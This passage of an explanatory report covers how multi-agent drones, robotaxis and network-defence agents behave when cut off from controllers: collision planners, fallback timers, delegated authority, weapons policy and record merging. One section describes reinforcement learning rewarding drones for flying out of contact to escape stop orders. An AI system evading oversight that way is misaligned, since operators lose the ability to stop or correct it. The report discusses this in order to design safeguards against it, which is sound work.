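3. It keeps flying its old path for a fixed waiting time, while checking the proposal against every message that arrives.
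4. If it finds a conflict, it discards the proposal and starts again. Otherwise it switches to the new path and announces the switch.

Teammates avoid both the drone's old path and its proposed path until they hear which one it is using. Kondo and colleagues prove that if every message arrives within the waiting time, at least one of any two drones with conflicting paths will detect the conflict in time to avoid a collision.

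In simulations with ten drones and added delays of up to 300 milliseconds, every Robust MADER run was free of collisions. With the earlier planner, MADER, 95% of runs were collision-free without added delay and 70% with the longest delay. Six physical drones then flew with Robust MADER, communicating directly with one another. The waiting time was 50 milliseconds, but some messages took far longer, up to 483 milliseconds in one demonstration, and the condition for the proof failed about a quarter of the time. The drones still didn't collide. This is encouraging, but it comes from a small number of flights and the proof doesn't explain it.

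Robust MADER doesn't protect against lost messages. If A's and C's proposals to each other are both lost, neither drone detects the conflict and both may switch. The method is better suited to slow but dependable links. Underwater vehicles three kilometres apart could in principle use a waiting time of a little over two seconds, if their modems delivered every message.

Kondo and colleagues describe another planner, AsyncBVC, that tolerates delayed and lost messages, even when the maximum delay is unknown. Each new path has to stay within boundaries that separated the vehicles earlier, which can rule out many good paths. The planner also guarantees collision avoidance only at the points it checks along each path.

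### Generating short plans from messages

*Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* trains a policy to avoid collisions by imitating an expert, CADRL, that had access to the state of every robot. Each robot observes its own goal, speed and size, and the position and velocity of its nearest neighbour. It turns these observations into a learned message, and an attention network combines the messages the robot receives into a summary $\bar{m}$.

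The policy then generates a short sequence of actions by flow matching. Training mixes an expert sequence $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$A_\lambda = \lambda A + (1-\lambda)\epsilon,$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all expert). A network learns to predict $A - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the expert's actions, from the mixture, the robot's observation and $\bar{m}$. To produce a plan, the robot starts with noise and moves in the predicted direction over several small steps. This suits collision avoidance because two robots may be able to pass on either side, and the policy can generate one choice or the other instead of an average that leads straight ahead.

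The network trains partly without messages, so it can also plan from a robot's own observation alone. For each plan after the first, the robot adds a little noise to its previous sequence and improves it in a single step. This tends to keep the robot from switching sides, and gives it a plan to follow when messages stop.

The dropout tests turned off communication for a share of each episode, without warning the robots. In the example runs described earlier, the robots coped at 50% and 75% dropout, but only one reached its goal at 95%. Over 50 random layouts at each dropout level, the success rate fell smoothly as dropout increased. If the silent steps were scattered at random, the mean outage would have been two steps at 50%, four at 75% and 20 at 95%. The policy's short plans could cover two or four steps much more easily than 20. The robots also varied in size. Each robot observes its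 neighbours' positions and velocities but not their sizes or goals, so it has little basis for predicting what they will do during a long silence.

No proof accompanies these results. Even with a working link, 3% of four-robot trials ended in a collision. The physical robots had no separate safety filter. Adding one would be sensible because it can still act when the plan is wrong, and a good plan can reduce how often the filter has to intervene.

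### What can void a guarantee

A proof about collisions holds only while its assumptions do, and the conditions that cause an outage can break several at once.

| Assumption | Where it matters | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours stay within a known speed or acceleration | Stopping margins; Book and Bradley's spheres | Wind carries a drone faster than its rated speed |
| The agent knows its own position | Nearly every method here | Jamming blocks satellite positioning as well as the radio |
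| Sensors detect every neighbour in range | Learned barriers; shields that use relative positions | Fog, dust or a ridge hides a neighbour |
| Teammates run the same filter | Learned barriers; split shields | One drone has old software, or an opponent has captured it |
| Messages arrive within a known time | Robust MADER | An outage begins |
| The simplified model matches the real environment | Shields | Engineers left out a way for agents to collide |

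An 8 m/s tailwind could raise neighbour C's ground speed to 18 m/s. In the five seconds between its last report and A's stop, C could move 90 metres instead of 50, and the 60-metre margin would be too small.

The assumption about teammates is hard to avoid. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) uses a line of cars as an example. A car can keep its distance from the one in front, but it can't always prevent the car behind from hitting it, so it has to rely on that car's shield. A rescue helicopter entering the search area wouldn't be running any drone's filter. The trials of the generative policy give a rough idea of the added risk. The share with a collision rose from 3% to 19% when two of the four robots ignored the others.

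### Agents that stay safe by freezing

An agent can satisfy a collision filter by not moving, but then it fails its task. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, agents used a hand-designed barrier and braked as hard as possible whenever they had no permitted action. Nearly all of them avoided collisions, but few reached their goals. GCBF+ did better, though fewer of its agents arrived as the space became more crowded. It relies on a simple controller to move agents toward their goals, and that controller can't resolve deadlocks, in which agents block one another. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026), which presents a planner built on GCBF+, left obstacles out of its tests with large teams because of this problem.

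Robust MADER also trades progress for safety. On a network with a central router, its drones stood still for 7 to 12 seconds of each one-minute flight, compared with 1 to 4 seconds for MADER. Test results should therefore include completed tasks as well as collisions, because a team can avoid collisions without completing its task.

Engineers can reduce freezing with rules that need no messages during the flight. If all the search drones slow to 5 m/s when contact fails, the margin is $7.5 + 5\tau$ metres plus vehicle size, and drones on strips 200 metres apart can keep moving for 38 seconds instead of 17. This works only if C slows down too, but C may not know that its reports aren't reaching A. Each drone should therefore also slow down when acknowledgements of its own reports stop.

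Giving each drone its own height band prevents collisions between drones as long as they stay in their bands, even when their information is out of date. No drone has to stop because another has stopped transmitting. However, some drones must search from a height that may not suit their cameras, and they still need an agreed order for descending. Where two drones have to share a space, a right-of-way rule loaded before launch can settle which moves first, so that they don't both wait.

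Stopping also isn't always safe. A fixed-wing drone can't hover, and a hovering one uses up its battery and may be in the path of a rescue helicopter. A filter can hold a drone in place for a while, but engineers have to decide beforehand how long the drone should wait and what it may do next without permission.

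## Deciding what an agent may do when it cannot reach its controller

An operator can't correct or stop a drone during an outage, so every limit on its behaviour has to be loaded beforehand in a form its software can apply without help.

These limits define the drone's delegated authority: which decisions it may take without asking, where, and for how long. Chan and colleagues describe such delegation as a temporary change, triggered by an event, that lasts for only part of a mission. They add that the plan has to cover the whole time a unit will be out of contact and still move the mission forward. The search drones therefore need instructions for finding the walker as well as a list of prohibitions.

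### Choosing which decisions to delegate

Delegating a decision makes sense when waiting for the controller would probably do more harm than a mistake. Suppose a search drone carries one first-aid kit, and its camera picks up a warm shape that may be the walker. It can't send the picture to the operator. If it waits and the shape is the walker, help arrives about ten minutes late. If it drops the kit and the shape is a sheep, the walker will wait an extra 30 minutes for another kit. Dropping the kit is the better choice when

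$$pH < (1-p)W,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the shape isn't the walker, $H$ is the delay from a wrong drop and $W$ is the delay from waiting. With $H = 30$ and $W = 10$, the drone should drop the kit when $p$ is below one in four.

This works only if engineers can put a figure on the harm and the drone's estimate of $p$ is roughly right. Neural networks are often overconfident, so engineers should check the estimate against real pictures first. Some decisions also depend on information that only the controller has, such as whether a rescue helicopter is coming. For the search team, the result might look like this:

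| Decision | During an outage | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Search the assigned strips | Allowed | Inside the valley, until the authority expires |
| Take over a silent teammate's strip | Allowed | In the drone's own height band |
| Drop the first-aid kit | Allowed | Only if the chance of a mistake is below one in four |
| Descend below 60 metres for a closer look | Not allowed | |
| Move the search to the next valley | Not allowed | |

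A drone can keep within a permitted area only as accurately as it knows its own position. If jamming blocks satellite positioning and the drone's position estimate drifts by one metre a second, the estimate could be 300 metres out after five minutes. To be sure of staying inside the area, the drone would then have to turn back when it appears to be 300 metres from the boundary.

Limits on what drones may do when out of contact belong in separate code that overrides the policy, as does the order to stop. This is particularly important with reinforcement learning, which can reward drones for losing contact. For example, if orders to stop reduce the drones' reward during training and flying behind a ridge blocks those orders, drones that fly behind ridges will earn more, so training will favour that habit even though nobody intended it. A fallback that ends the mission has the opposite effect,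 because drones then lose reward during long outages. Engineers can check for the problem by comparing how much time drones spend out of contact when trained with and without orders to stop.

### Setting the timer

Fallback behaviour is what an agent does, as agreed in advance, once a link has been down for a given time. A timer usually triggers this behaviour, and it restarts whenever an authenticated message arrives from the controller.

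Suppose outages on the operator's link last ten minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution, the continuous-time equivalent of outages in the simple two-state model. If the mean is $\theta$ and authority lapses after a time $T$, the share of outages that trigger the fallback is

$$\Pr(L > T) = e^{-T/\theta}.$$

With a five-minute timer, this is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%. The next table gives the results for other timer settings. The third column assumes that each mission has two outages and that a fallback ends the mission. The last column assumes a speed of ten metres per second.

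| Timer | Outages that trigger the fallback | Missions completed | Distance a drone can fly before its authority lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 82% | 3% | 1.2 km |
| 5 minutes | 61% | 15% | 3 km |
| 10 minutes | 37% | 40% | 6 km |
| 20 minutes | 14% | 75% | 12 km |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 90% | 18 km |

Lengthening the timer from 5 to 20 minutes raises the share of completed missions from 15% to 75%. But an operator who wants the drone to stop may then have to wait up to 20 minutes, by which time it could be 12 kilometres away. Restricting the drone to a small area reduces that distance, so a team confined to one valley can reasonably have a longer timer than a team that may roam.

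The shape of the distribution of outage lengths matters as well as its mean. If outages follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten minutes, a drone that has already waited five minutes can expect to wait another ten. Real outages are often a mixture, though. Suppose half come from ridges and last one minute on average, while half come from jamming and last 19. The overall mean is still ten minutes, but a five-minute timer triggers the fallback in only 39% of outages. Jamming causes nearly all of those, and they last about 19 more minutes on average. On such a link, a timer of a few minutes lets the drones keep flying through the short outages and triggers the fallback in the long ones.

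An operator can better predict what a drone will do after losing contact if the drone's authority expires at a stated clock time. Every minute, the operator could send a signed message that permits the drone to continue until a given time, such as 10:25. If the link then fails, the operator knows that the drone will start its fallback by 10:25, because both are following a rule loaded before launch. If the operator has sent an extension to 10:26 but received no acknowledgement, the safe assumption is 10:26, since the extension may have arrived. A helicopter pilot waiting for the drones to clear the airspace should add a margin for clock errors and for the time the drones need to leave.

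Some conditions must trigger a fallback before the timer runs out. Suppose a drone has 12 minutes of charge and is five minutes' flight from base. If it keeps two minutes in reserve, it can stay at that distance for five more minutes, even if its timer allows longer. If it is flying directly away from base, it must turn back within two and a half minutes, because each minute outwards adds a minute to the return flight. Losing its position or reaching the edge of its area should also trigger a fallback immediately.

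### Continue, hold, return, land or shut down

Each common fallback is right in some places and dangerous in others.

| Fallback | Where it works | Where it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | A short outage in empty airspace | A rescue helicopter enters the valley and the operator can't recall the drones |
| Hold | A drone hovering over open ground | A driverless car stops in a junction and blocks a fire engine |
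| Return | A clear route home and working satellite positioning | An opponent follows a military drone back to its operator |
| Land | A low battery over a field | The drone is above a lake or a motorway |
| Shut down | A warehouse robot on a flat floor | A network defender switches itself off with an intruder still inside |

Because the right fallback changes during a flight, engineers can assign one to each part of the map, such as "return" over the lake and "land" over the fields. They can also arrange fallbacks in a sequence. A search drone might keep searching for two minutes after losing contact, then climb within its height band to try to regain it. After five minutes it would stop searching and hover, and after eight it would fly home by a stored route. If it ran short of charge on the way, it would land at the nearest marked site. The climb comes before the steps that give up the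 search because it takes little time or charge and may restore contact.

A team's fallbacks also have to work together. If the operator's transmitter fails, all four drones will lose their authority at about the same time and head for the same landing site, so they need separate heights and an order of arrival. If a ridge cuts off only one drone, a teammate can pass on the operator's signed messages. Drones should never be able to issue permission themselves, because four drones that could renew one another's authority might carry on without the operator until their batteries ran out.

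### Civil drones and stalled robotaxis

Civil rules mostly leave the choice of fallback to the maker or operator. The current US rules for small drones, Part 107, normally require pilots to keep the aircraft in sight and make sure it will pose no undue hazard if they lose control of it. European Union product rules require several classes of small drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost data link or end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to others. Larger uncrewed aircraft in US airspace can signal a lost link to air traffic controllers by setting their transponders to code 7400. Controllers can then keep other aircraft away, provided they know the route the uncrewed aircraft will fly by itself.

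Lost links matter more when the pilot can't see the aircraft. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that US operators have depended on case-by-case waivers for such flights, although inspections can cover dozens of miles. A proposed rule called Part 108 would let qualified operators make them routinely. In January 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reopened comments on parts of the proposal, including right of way and how drones detect and avoid other aircraft. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the FAA sent the final rule for White House review on 10 July. The text was not yet public then, and the rule was still under review when CSIS wrote about it.

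Stopping and waiting can cause problems when an agent loses contact, as it has with driverless taxis. These cars drive themselves but can request help from remote staff when a situation is unclear. In August 2023, about ten taxis run by the company Cruise stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise blamed a music festival that had overloaded the mobile network and delayed its contact with the cars.

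On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stalled in the streets. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests for confirmation came in a burst, and some cars waited so long for answers that they added to the congestion.

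A working radio link was therefore not enough, because a late answer has the same effect as an outage on a car waiting at a junction. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. Nine people can just keep up. If a power cut makes each car ask ten times an hour, the company needs 84 people. With 20 people on duty, it would have more than twice the staff it needs on a normal day, but its backlog would grow by 7,600 requests an hour during the power cut.

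Waymo responded mainly by delegating more decisions to its cars. It planned to send them information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. This makes sense if the cars were nearly always right when they asked for confirmation. It also removes a human check at junctions that are more dangerous than usual, so Waymo would need to know how often remote staff had answered no.

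### Network defenders and false controllers

In 2016, a NATO research group began designing a reference architecture for software agents that defend military networks largely by themselves. Each agent runs on a computer, such as one inside a vehicle or drone. It observes that computer's state, plans, chooses and carries out actions, cooperates with other agents where possible, and learns from the results. The architecture provides for human control but assumes that an intruder may cut the agent off from its monitoring centre or impersonate the centre.

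Shutting down is a poor fallback when an intruder may be blocking messages or forging orders. If the agent shuts down after five minutes of silence, an intruder only has to block its messages for five minutes to disable it. A forged order to stop has the same effect immediately. For the search drones, a forged order would interrupt the search, which is harmful, but the drones could start again. On a network, it could remove the defence just when the intruder needed it gone. Authentication can expose a forged order only if the intruder hasn't stolen the centre's keys, and the software trying to steal them may be running on the same computer as the agent. Engineers could require two separate keys for any order that weakens the defence.

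The NATO design allows an agent to take destructive actions, such as deleting software, only on its own computer and only within rules of engagement that people have set in advance. Reversible actions are easier to delegate. If the agent quarantines a harmless file, someone can restore it after the outage, whereas a deleted file may be gone for good. Even a reversible action like quarantine can do lasting damage, though, if the file belongs to a moving vehicle's steering system.

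### The US directive on autonomous weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the best-known written policy on delegated authority for weapons. It covers neither unarmed vehicles nor cyber tools, so it would not apply to the search drones and network defenders. The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves once someone has activated them, from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

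The first version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) included a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles. Designers had to make sure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" such a weapon "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" unless an authorised operator had already selected them.

The Department of Defense dropped that clause, which is still widely associated with the directive, when it replaced the 2012 version with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The practical difference may be small. Under the 2023 text, a weapon can avoid a special review by senior officials as a semi-autonomous system only if its makers do not intend it to act autonomously in any mode. A drone designed to choose its own targets when the link fails would therefore need the review unless another exemption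 applied. However, the old clause specified how a weapon had to behave during an outage, while the new text relies on a definition based on intention and on general requirements to keep failures rare. Neither version prohibits autonomous weapons from attacking without a link.

The 2023 text does require a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend, or else end the attack or obtain further input from the operator. If the weapon can't meet those limits and can't reach the operator, it has to end the attack. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the limit on area is new. He concludes that the department can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The directive sets no maximum for either, though, so a commander could still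 intend a long mission over a large area.

Another change makes the link more important. The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons from senior review, such as those that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The exemption covers only attacks on equipment, not on people. The 2012 version exempted these weapons only where people were present, and Scharre notes that someone on the spot could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 version extends the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and lets the operator supervise from elsewhere over a network, so an outage can now prevent the operator from stopping the weapon.

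The directive lists jamming and "communications degradation" among the causes of failure. It requires designers to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level, but they needn't minimise that risk by building a weapon that never attacks. A weapon that always aborts when its link fails would therefore satisfy the directive, but the directive doesn't require one.

What a weapon does when it cannot reach its controller also depends on how armed forces choose to use it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons can already act with full autonomy, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. Changing what these weapons do in an outage may therefore require no new hardware.

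CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and then review it every year. The department does not appear to have published an update by early December. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum also orders the armed forces to adopt AI faster and reverses several of the previous administration's oversight requirements. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to warn that a hasty revision could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked how the department would protect them if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

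Public descriptions of the policy often go further than its text. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says a human is always in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the directive did not require this and never used the phrase. The 2023 text doesn't use it either. Both statements could be true if the official was describing practice, but practice can change without a new directive.

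Congress may add firmer rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a 2026 proposal that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safes for manual control. If the law required the operator to be able to intervene throughout an attack, a weapon would have to break off the attack whenever its link failed. If it required only a control that works while the link is up, it would change little about what a weapon may do during an outage.

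### Whether force needs a person who can intervene

The case for letting weapons act without a link starts from jamming, because an opponent with a jammer can stop any weapon that has to abort when it loses contact. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes autonomous weapons as a possible way to operate where communications are degraded or denied. It also reports that some senior officials think the United States may be compelled to develop them if its competitors do.

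Opponents of autonomous weapons reply that drones can overcome jamming in other ways, such as the fibre-optic cables and extra radio frequencies used in Ukraine. But a cable restricts where a drone can fly, and jammers can spread to new frequencies too. Onboard autonomy is also limited, because most drones can't yet carry the most capable AI models.

The argument for keeping a person able to intervene is that the situation can change quickly. After the operator approves an attack, a school bus may drive up to the target, or the soldiers there may surrender. The law of war requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one or has special protection. During an outage, the operator can neither learn of the change nor call off the weapon, so the attack will stop only if the weapon's software recognises the change.

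Supporters of autonomy answer that the law has long accepted weapons that people can't stop after launch, such as artillery shells. The US directive classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only the targets the crew selected. An onboard tracker may also be safer than none, since a drone that has lost contact with its pilot and has no guidance could come down anywhere.

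The comparison with a shell holds for a weapon that follows a chosen target for its last few seconds, but it is much weaker for one that searches for a target. A shell lands near where the crew aimed it within a minute or two, whereas a drone flying at 30 metres per second for five minutes could strike anywhere within nine kilometres, an area of about 250 square kilometres. After half an hour, the area would be 36 times as large. The operator can't have checked all of it for civilians. The directive reflects part of this difference, because sending a weapon to attack any tank of a particular model doesn't count as selecting a specific group of targets.

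Disagreement is strongest over weapons that choose among targets long after a person last assessed the area. Tight limits on how long and where a weapon may operate reduce this disagreement, because the operator's assessment is still fairly recent when the weapon strikes. But people who object in principle to a machine choosing to kill a person would still reject a well-tested weapon with a five-minute timer if it targets people.

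### Human judgement and human control in the Geneva talks

Governments have expressed this disagreement largely through the words "judgement" and "control". The US directive requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An operator can exercise judgement before launch, so a weapon could meet this standard during an outage. Many readings of "control" include being able to step in after launch, which requires a working link.

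Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, prefers "control" because it covers both the mental judgement and the physical act needed to prevent harm. It criticised the 2023 directive for removing the word in several places and for failing to explain what level of judgement is appropriate. A defence official answered that removing "control" made the text clearer, because the word had raised questions about how it differed from judgement. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks in Geneva, the United States also argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike has control over the weapon but exercises little judgement.

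The point about inattentive operators is fair, but it doesn't show that attentive ones are unnecessary. An attentive operator who notices the bus can call off the attack only if the order gets through.

Other governments hold positions between these. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. Australia was not among them. British defence policy uses both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control", which it says can come from human involvement suited to the context. NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility.

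The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, made a more detailed proposal in 2021. It recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and on where armed forces may use them, for instance only where there are no civilians. It also wanted people to be able to supervise these weapons, intervene and deactivate them in time. Read strictly, this last requirement rules out attacks during an outage, though on a looser reading a weapon might comply if it stopped by itself before the situation could change much.

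Human Rights Watch similarly wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. By its count, more than 70 countries considered a new treaty necessary by early 2023. The United States opposed negotiating new law and proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, *The Science Diplomat* reported that month. Experts have two years to draft the text. The governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

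## Reconnecting, and learning between outages

When a link returns after a long outage, the agents at its two ends have been acting on different information. Suppose a ridge splits the four search drones into two pairs for twenty minutes, A with B and C with D, and only C and D can still reach the operator. By the time the pairs meet again, several things may have diverged:

- **Maps.** Each pair has searched ground that the other pair still lists as unsearched.
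- **Beliefs about teammates.** A has been predicting C's position for twenty minutes and may be far out.
- **Task assignments.** A and C have each claimed sector 7.
- **Orders.** C and D have received an order to keep out of the north gully, but A and B haven't.
- **Policies.** If the drones kept learning, they may no longer behave alike.

### A safe order of repair

When agents reconnect, the contact may be short. *CC-OPI* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) simulated ten delivery drones with a radio range of 250 metres. Pairs of drones came into contact about 15 times per mission, for a median of 12 seconds. In 12 seconds, a 9.6-kilobit-per-second radio can send about 14 kilobytes. That is easily enough for one drone's full task records, which took up at most 568 bytes in the simulation, but a 100-kilobyte photograph would need 83 seconds.

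Chan and colleagues therefore want a policy that sends crucial data first, in case the link drops again, with timestamps so that receivers can put it in order. For the search team, the repair could go as follows:

1. The drones authenticate each other. Each sends a new random number for the other to return with a valid tag, so an old recording won't work. They also pass on any signed notice from the operator that a captured drone's key is no longer valid.
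2. They exchange the essentials, all with timestamps. Orders go first, then positions and courses, possible sightings of the walker, and records of searched and claimed ground. Photographs and logs wait until the end.
3. They settle conflicting claims with a rule that engineers loaded before launch.
4. They resume joint action.

The last step needs care because A can't be certain that C has received its messages. The change has to be safe even if only one drone makes it, so A should keep its wide outage margins until C's reports arrive regularly and acknowledge A's own. A policy with a recurrent memory may also need time to recover from twenty minutes of wrong predictions, which its memory still reflects. *A Case Study in Recovery of Drones using Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) treats a drone's separation from its swarm as a loss of synchronisation between the drone and its supervisor, and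 similarly restores synchronisation before the drone rejoins. The evidence comes from simulation.

Chan and colleagues expect people to verify some critical data after a severe disruption. A possible sighting of the walker would be a good candidate for this check.

### Gossip and mergeable data

One way to combine records is to choose a leader that merges them for everyone. In *Hastily Formed Knowledge Networks and Distributed Situation Awareness for Collaborative Robotics* (2021), two groups that reconnect elect a single "merge master". But if the link keeps dropping, the agents have to keep holding elections.

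Gossip needs no leader. Each drone sends what it knows, including what it has learned from others, to any drone it meets. If C meets A, then A can update B and C can update D, even if B and D never meet. For this to work, the drones must get the same result whatever order the records arrive in, and however many times each one arrives.

Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) have this property. As Preguiça, Baquero and Shapiro (2018), in *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, define them, anyone can change their own copy without consulting the others, and any two copies that have received the same updates are identical. In the version that *ConflictSync* (2025) describes, merging two copies produces the smallest state that includes everything in both. If $\sqcup$ stands for merging, then

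$$x \sqcup y = y \sqcup x, \qquad (x \sqcup y) \sqcup z = x \sqcup (y \sqcup z), \qquad x \sqcup x = x.$$

The simplest example is a set that can only grow. If A and B have searched sectors 1, 2 and 5, and C and D have searched 1, 3 and 4, the merged set contains sectors 1 to 5, and it stays the same if C's list is received twice.

That last property matters for beliefs about where the walker is. Suppose the walker has a 50% chance of being in sector 1, and B searches it with a camera that would find the walker 80% of the time. When B finds nothing, the chance falls to 17%. If A and C both received B's report before the outage and later combine their probabilities as if they were independent evidence, they count B's search twice and get 4%. They should instead merge their lists of individual searches, which removes the duplicate, and recalculate the probability from the merged list.

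A set that only grows also keeps false entries forever. If a captured drone falsely lists sector 6 as searched, gossip spreads the entry to the whole team. Each entry should therefore record which drone made the search and when. The team can then discount every entry from a drone that turns out to be compromised, and repeat older searches in case the walker has moved.

Gossip can use a lot of messages. *A Distributed Computing Framework for Satellite Swarms* (Fielding, Demazure and colleagues, 2026) tested mergeable data on a simulated network of 66 satellites. The ground station had to send an update only once instead of 66 times. The satellites then needed 177 messages to spread it if each passed it to all its other neighbours, but only 65 if they used a fixed tree of routes. But one broken link in a tree cuts off everything beyond it, so a team that expects outages may do better with the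 extra messages. The simulated links lost only 0.001% of traffic and the network never split, so the test doesn't show how either method copes with an outage.

Drones can also save capacity by sending only what has changed, as *Delta State Replicated Data Types* (Almeida, Shoker and Baquero, 2016) proposes. No method can merge information that never arrives, so *HECTOR* (2026), which coordinates fleets of robots, relies on the network being connected often enough for missed updates to get through.

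### Two claims on one sector

The drones now have to decide which of them will search sector 7. A claimed it at 10:04 and has searched 60% of it, while C claimed it at 10:09 and is still on its way.

A common mergeable type, the last-write-wins register, keeps the value with the latest timestamp. It would give the sector to C and waste A's lead. All four drones would agree, because a mergeable type guarantees agreement but not a sensible outcome. Preguiça and colleagues stress that the designer has to define what simultaneous updates mean.

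The same register works well for the operator's orders. In Fielding and colleagues' test, every update came from the ground, so the latest update was always the right one. If the operator numbers every order, A and B can accept order 13 from C and discard order 12. Orders on different subjects need separate registers. Otherwise, a new height limit could erase the order to avoid the gully.

A better rule for claims is that the drone that has searched more of the sector keeps it, with ties going to the drone whose letter comes first. C then gives up sector 7 when it receives A's claim. If the link drops before that claim arrives, both drones search the sector, which wastes time but leaves no gap. They can't both give it up, provided that a drone's progress never falls while it holds a claim. For both to give it up, each would have to receive a claim from the other that beat its own. Neither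 drone's progress can have fallen after it sent its claim, so each would have to be ahead of the other, which is impossible.

Rules based on distance lack this protection, because a drone can move away from a target as well as towards it. Liu and Zhang point out that under these rules, a drone on its final approach can also lose its task to a teammate with a marginally better bid, and tasks may pass back and forth as groups merge. Their method locks a task once a drone is within 50 metres of it or has begun work.

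With this and other changes, their simulated drones completed about 80% of the tasks they could have reached in time. Standard methods that fixed all assignments at the start completed 58–62%. Most of the improvement came from replanning during the flight, which alone raised one standard method's completion rate by 12 percentage points. Liu and Zhang's own changes, including the lock, added another seven points. The simulation assumed synchronised clocks and gave every drone the full list of tasks in advance.

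Drones can also avoid conflicts by claiming fewer tasks in advance. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) observes that when robots commit to more tasks, lost messages can leave more outdated claims unresolved. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compared six allocation methods on four simulated robots. It tested three of the methods at planning depths from two to twelve tasks, with a perfect link and with 25% message loss. For all three, a depth of two was best for keeping the longest route short.

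Lott and Honary also describe how an old message can undo a newer claim. If A releases sector 7 and B then claims it, A's release may reach D after B's claim. To prevent this, a release in one of their methods cancels only the claim it refers to and can't erase a stronger one.

### Whether to keep learning while apart

Merging can repair records, but it can't reconcile the policies of two agents that have learned different habits. Suppose that during the outage A learns to pass oncoming drones on the left, while C still passes on the right. Either habit is safe if every drone shares it, but when A and C meet head-on, they both swerve to the same side and could collide.

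*Model-Based Decentralized Policy Optimization* (2023) describes the general problem that a team's joint policy may change a great deal when all agents update their policies at once. Small updates limit this change, but they slow learning and still add up across agents. If each of four drones independently changes its action in 5% of situations, at least one drone will act differently in about 19% of them. With ten drones, the figure is 40%.

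Separate learning also undermines imaginary play, which assumes that everyone still follows the shared policy, and MARO and Herald, which predict teammates from their past behaviour. It makes earlier safety tests much less useful too. If each of four drones may have made zero to five updates, the team could be in any of 1,296 combinations of versions, of which engineers will have tested only one.

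A single flight provides little data to learn from anyway. The StarCraft teams described below trained for 2 to 40 million steps. At one step a second, even 2 million would take 23 days.

Freezing the policy is therefore the sensible default for a search that lasts a few hours. It keeps the drones predictable and the tests relevant, but the drones can't adjust if conditions differ from those in training.

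A compromise is to let each drone adapt one small part, such as its estimate of the wind, within a range that engineers have tested. The drone can report the value when contact returns. It shouldn't adapt anything its teammates rely on, such as which side it passes them on.

The drones can also log their experience for training after they regain contact. Chan and colleagues note that training needs extensive raw data and computing power in the same place, so either the data or the computers must be moved. For the search team, the easiest place to combine the logs is the base. Engineers can then train one new policy, test it and load it onto every drone before the next flight. If they sent it out mid-flight and the link dropped partway through, the drones could end up running different policies.

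### Learning from outdated data

Logged data describes what happened under an old policy. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reweights old experience according to how far the policy has since moved, a technique called importance sampling. If teammates chose actions $a$ with probability $\pi_{\text{old}}(a)$ and would now choose them with probability $\pi_{\text{new}}(a)$, each record gets the weight

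$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}.$$

Suppose three teammates each used to turn left half the time and now do so 70% of the time. A record in which all three turned left gets a weight of $1.4^3$, or 2.74, and one in which all three turned right gets 0.22. The weights become more uneven as the policies move further, until a few records dominate the estimate.

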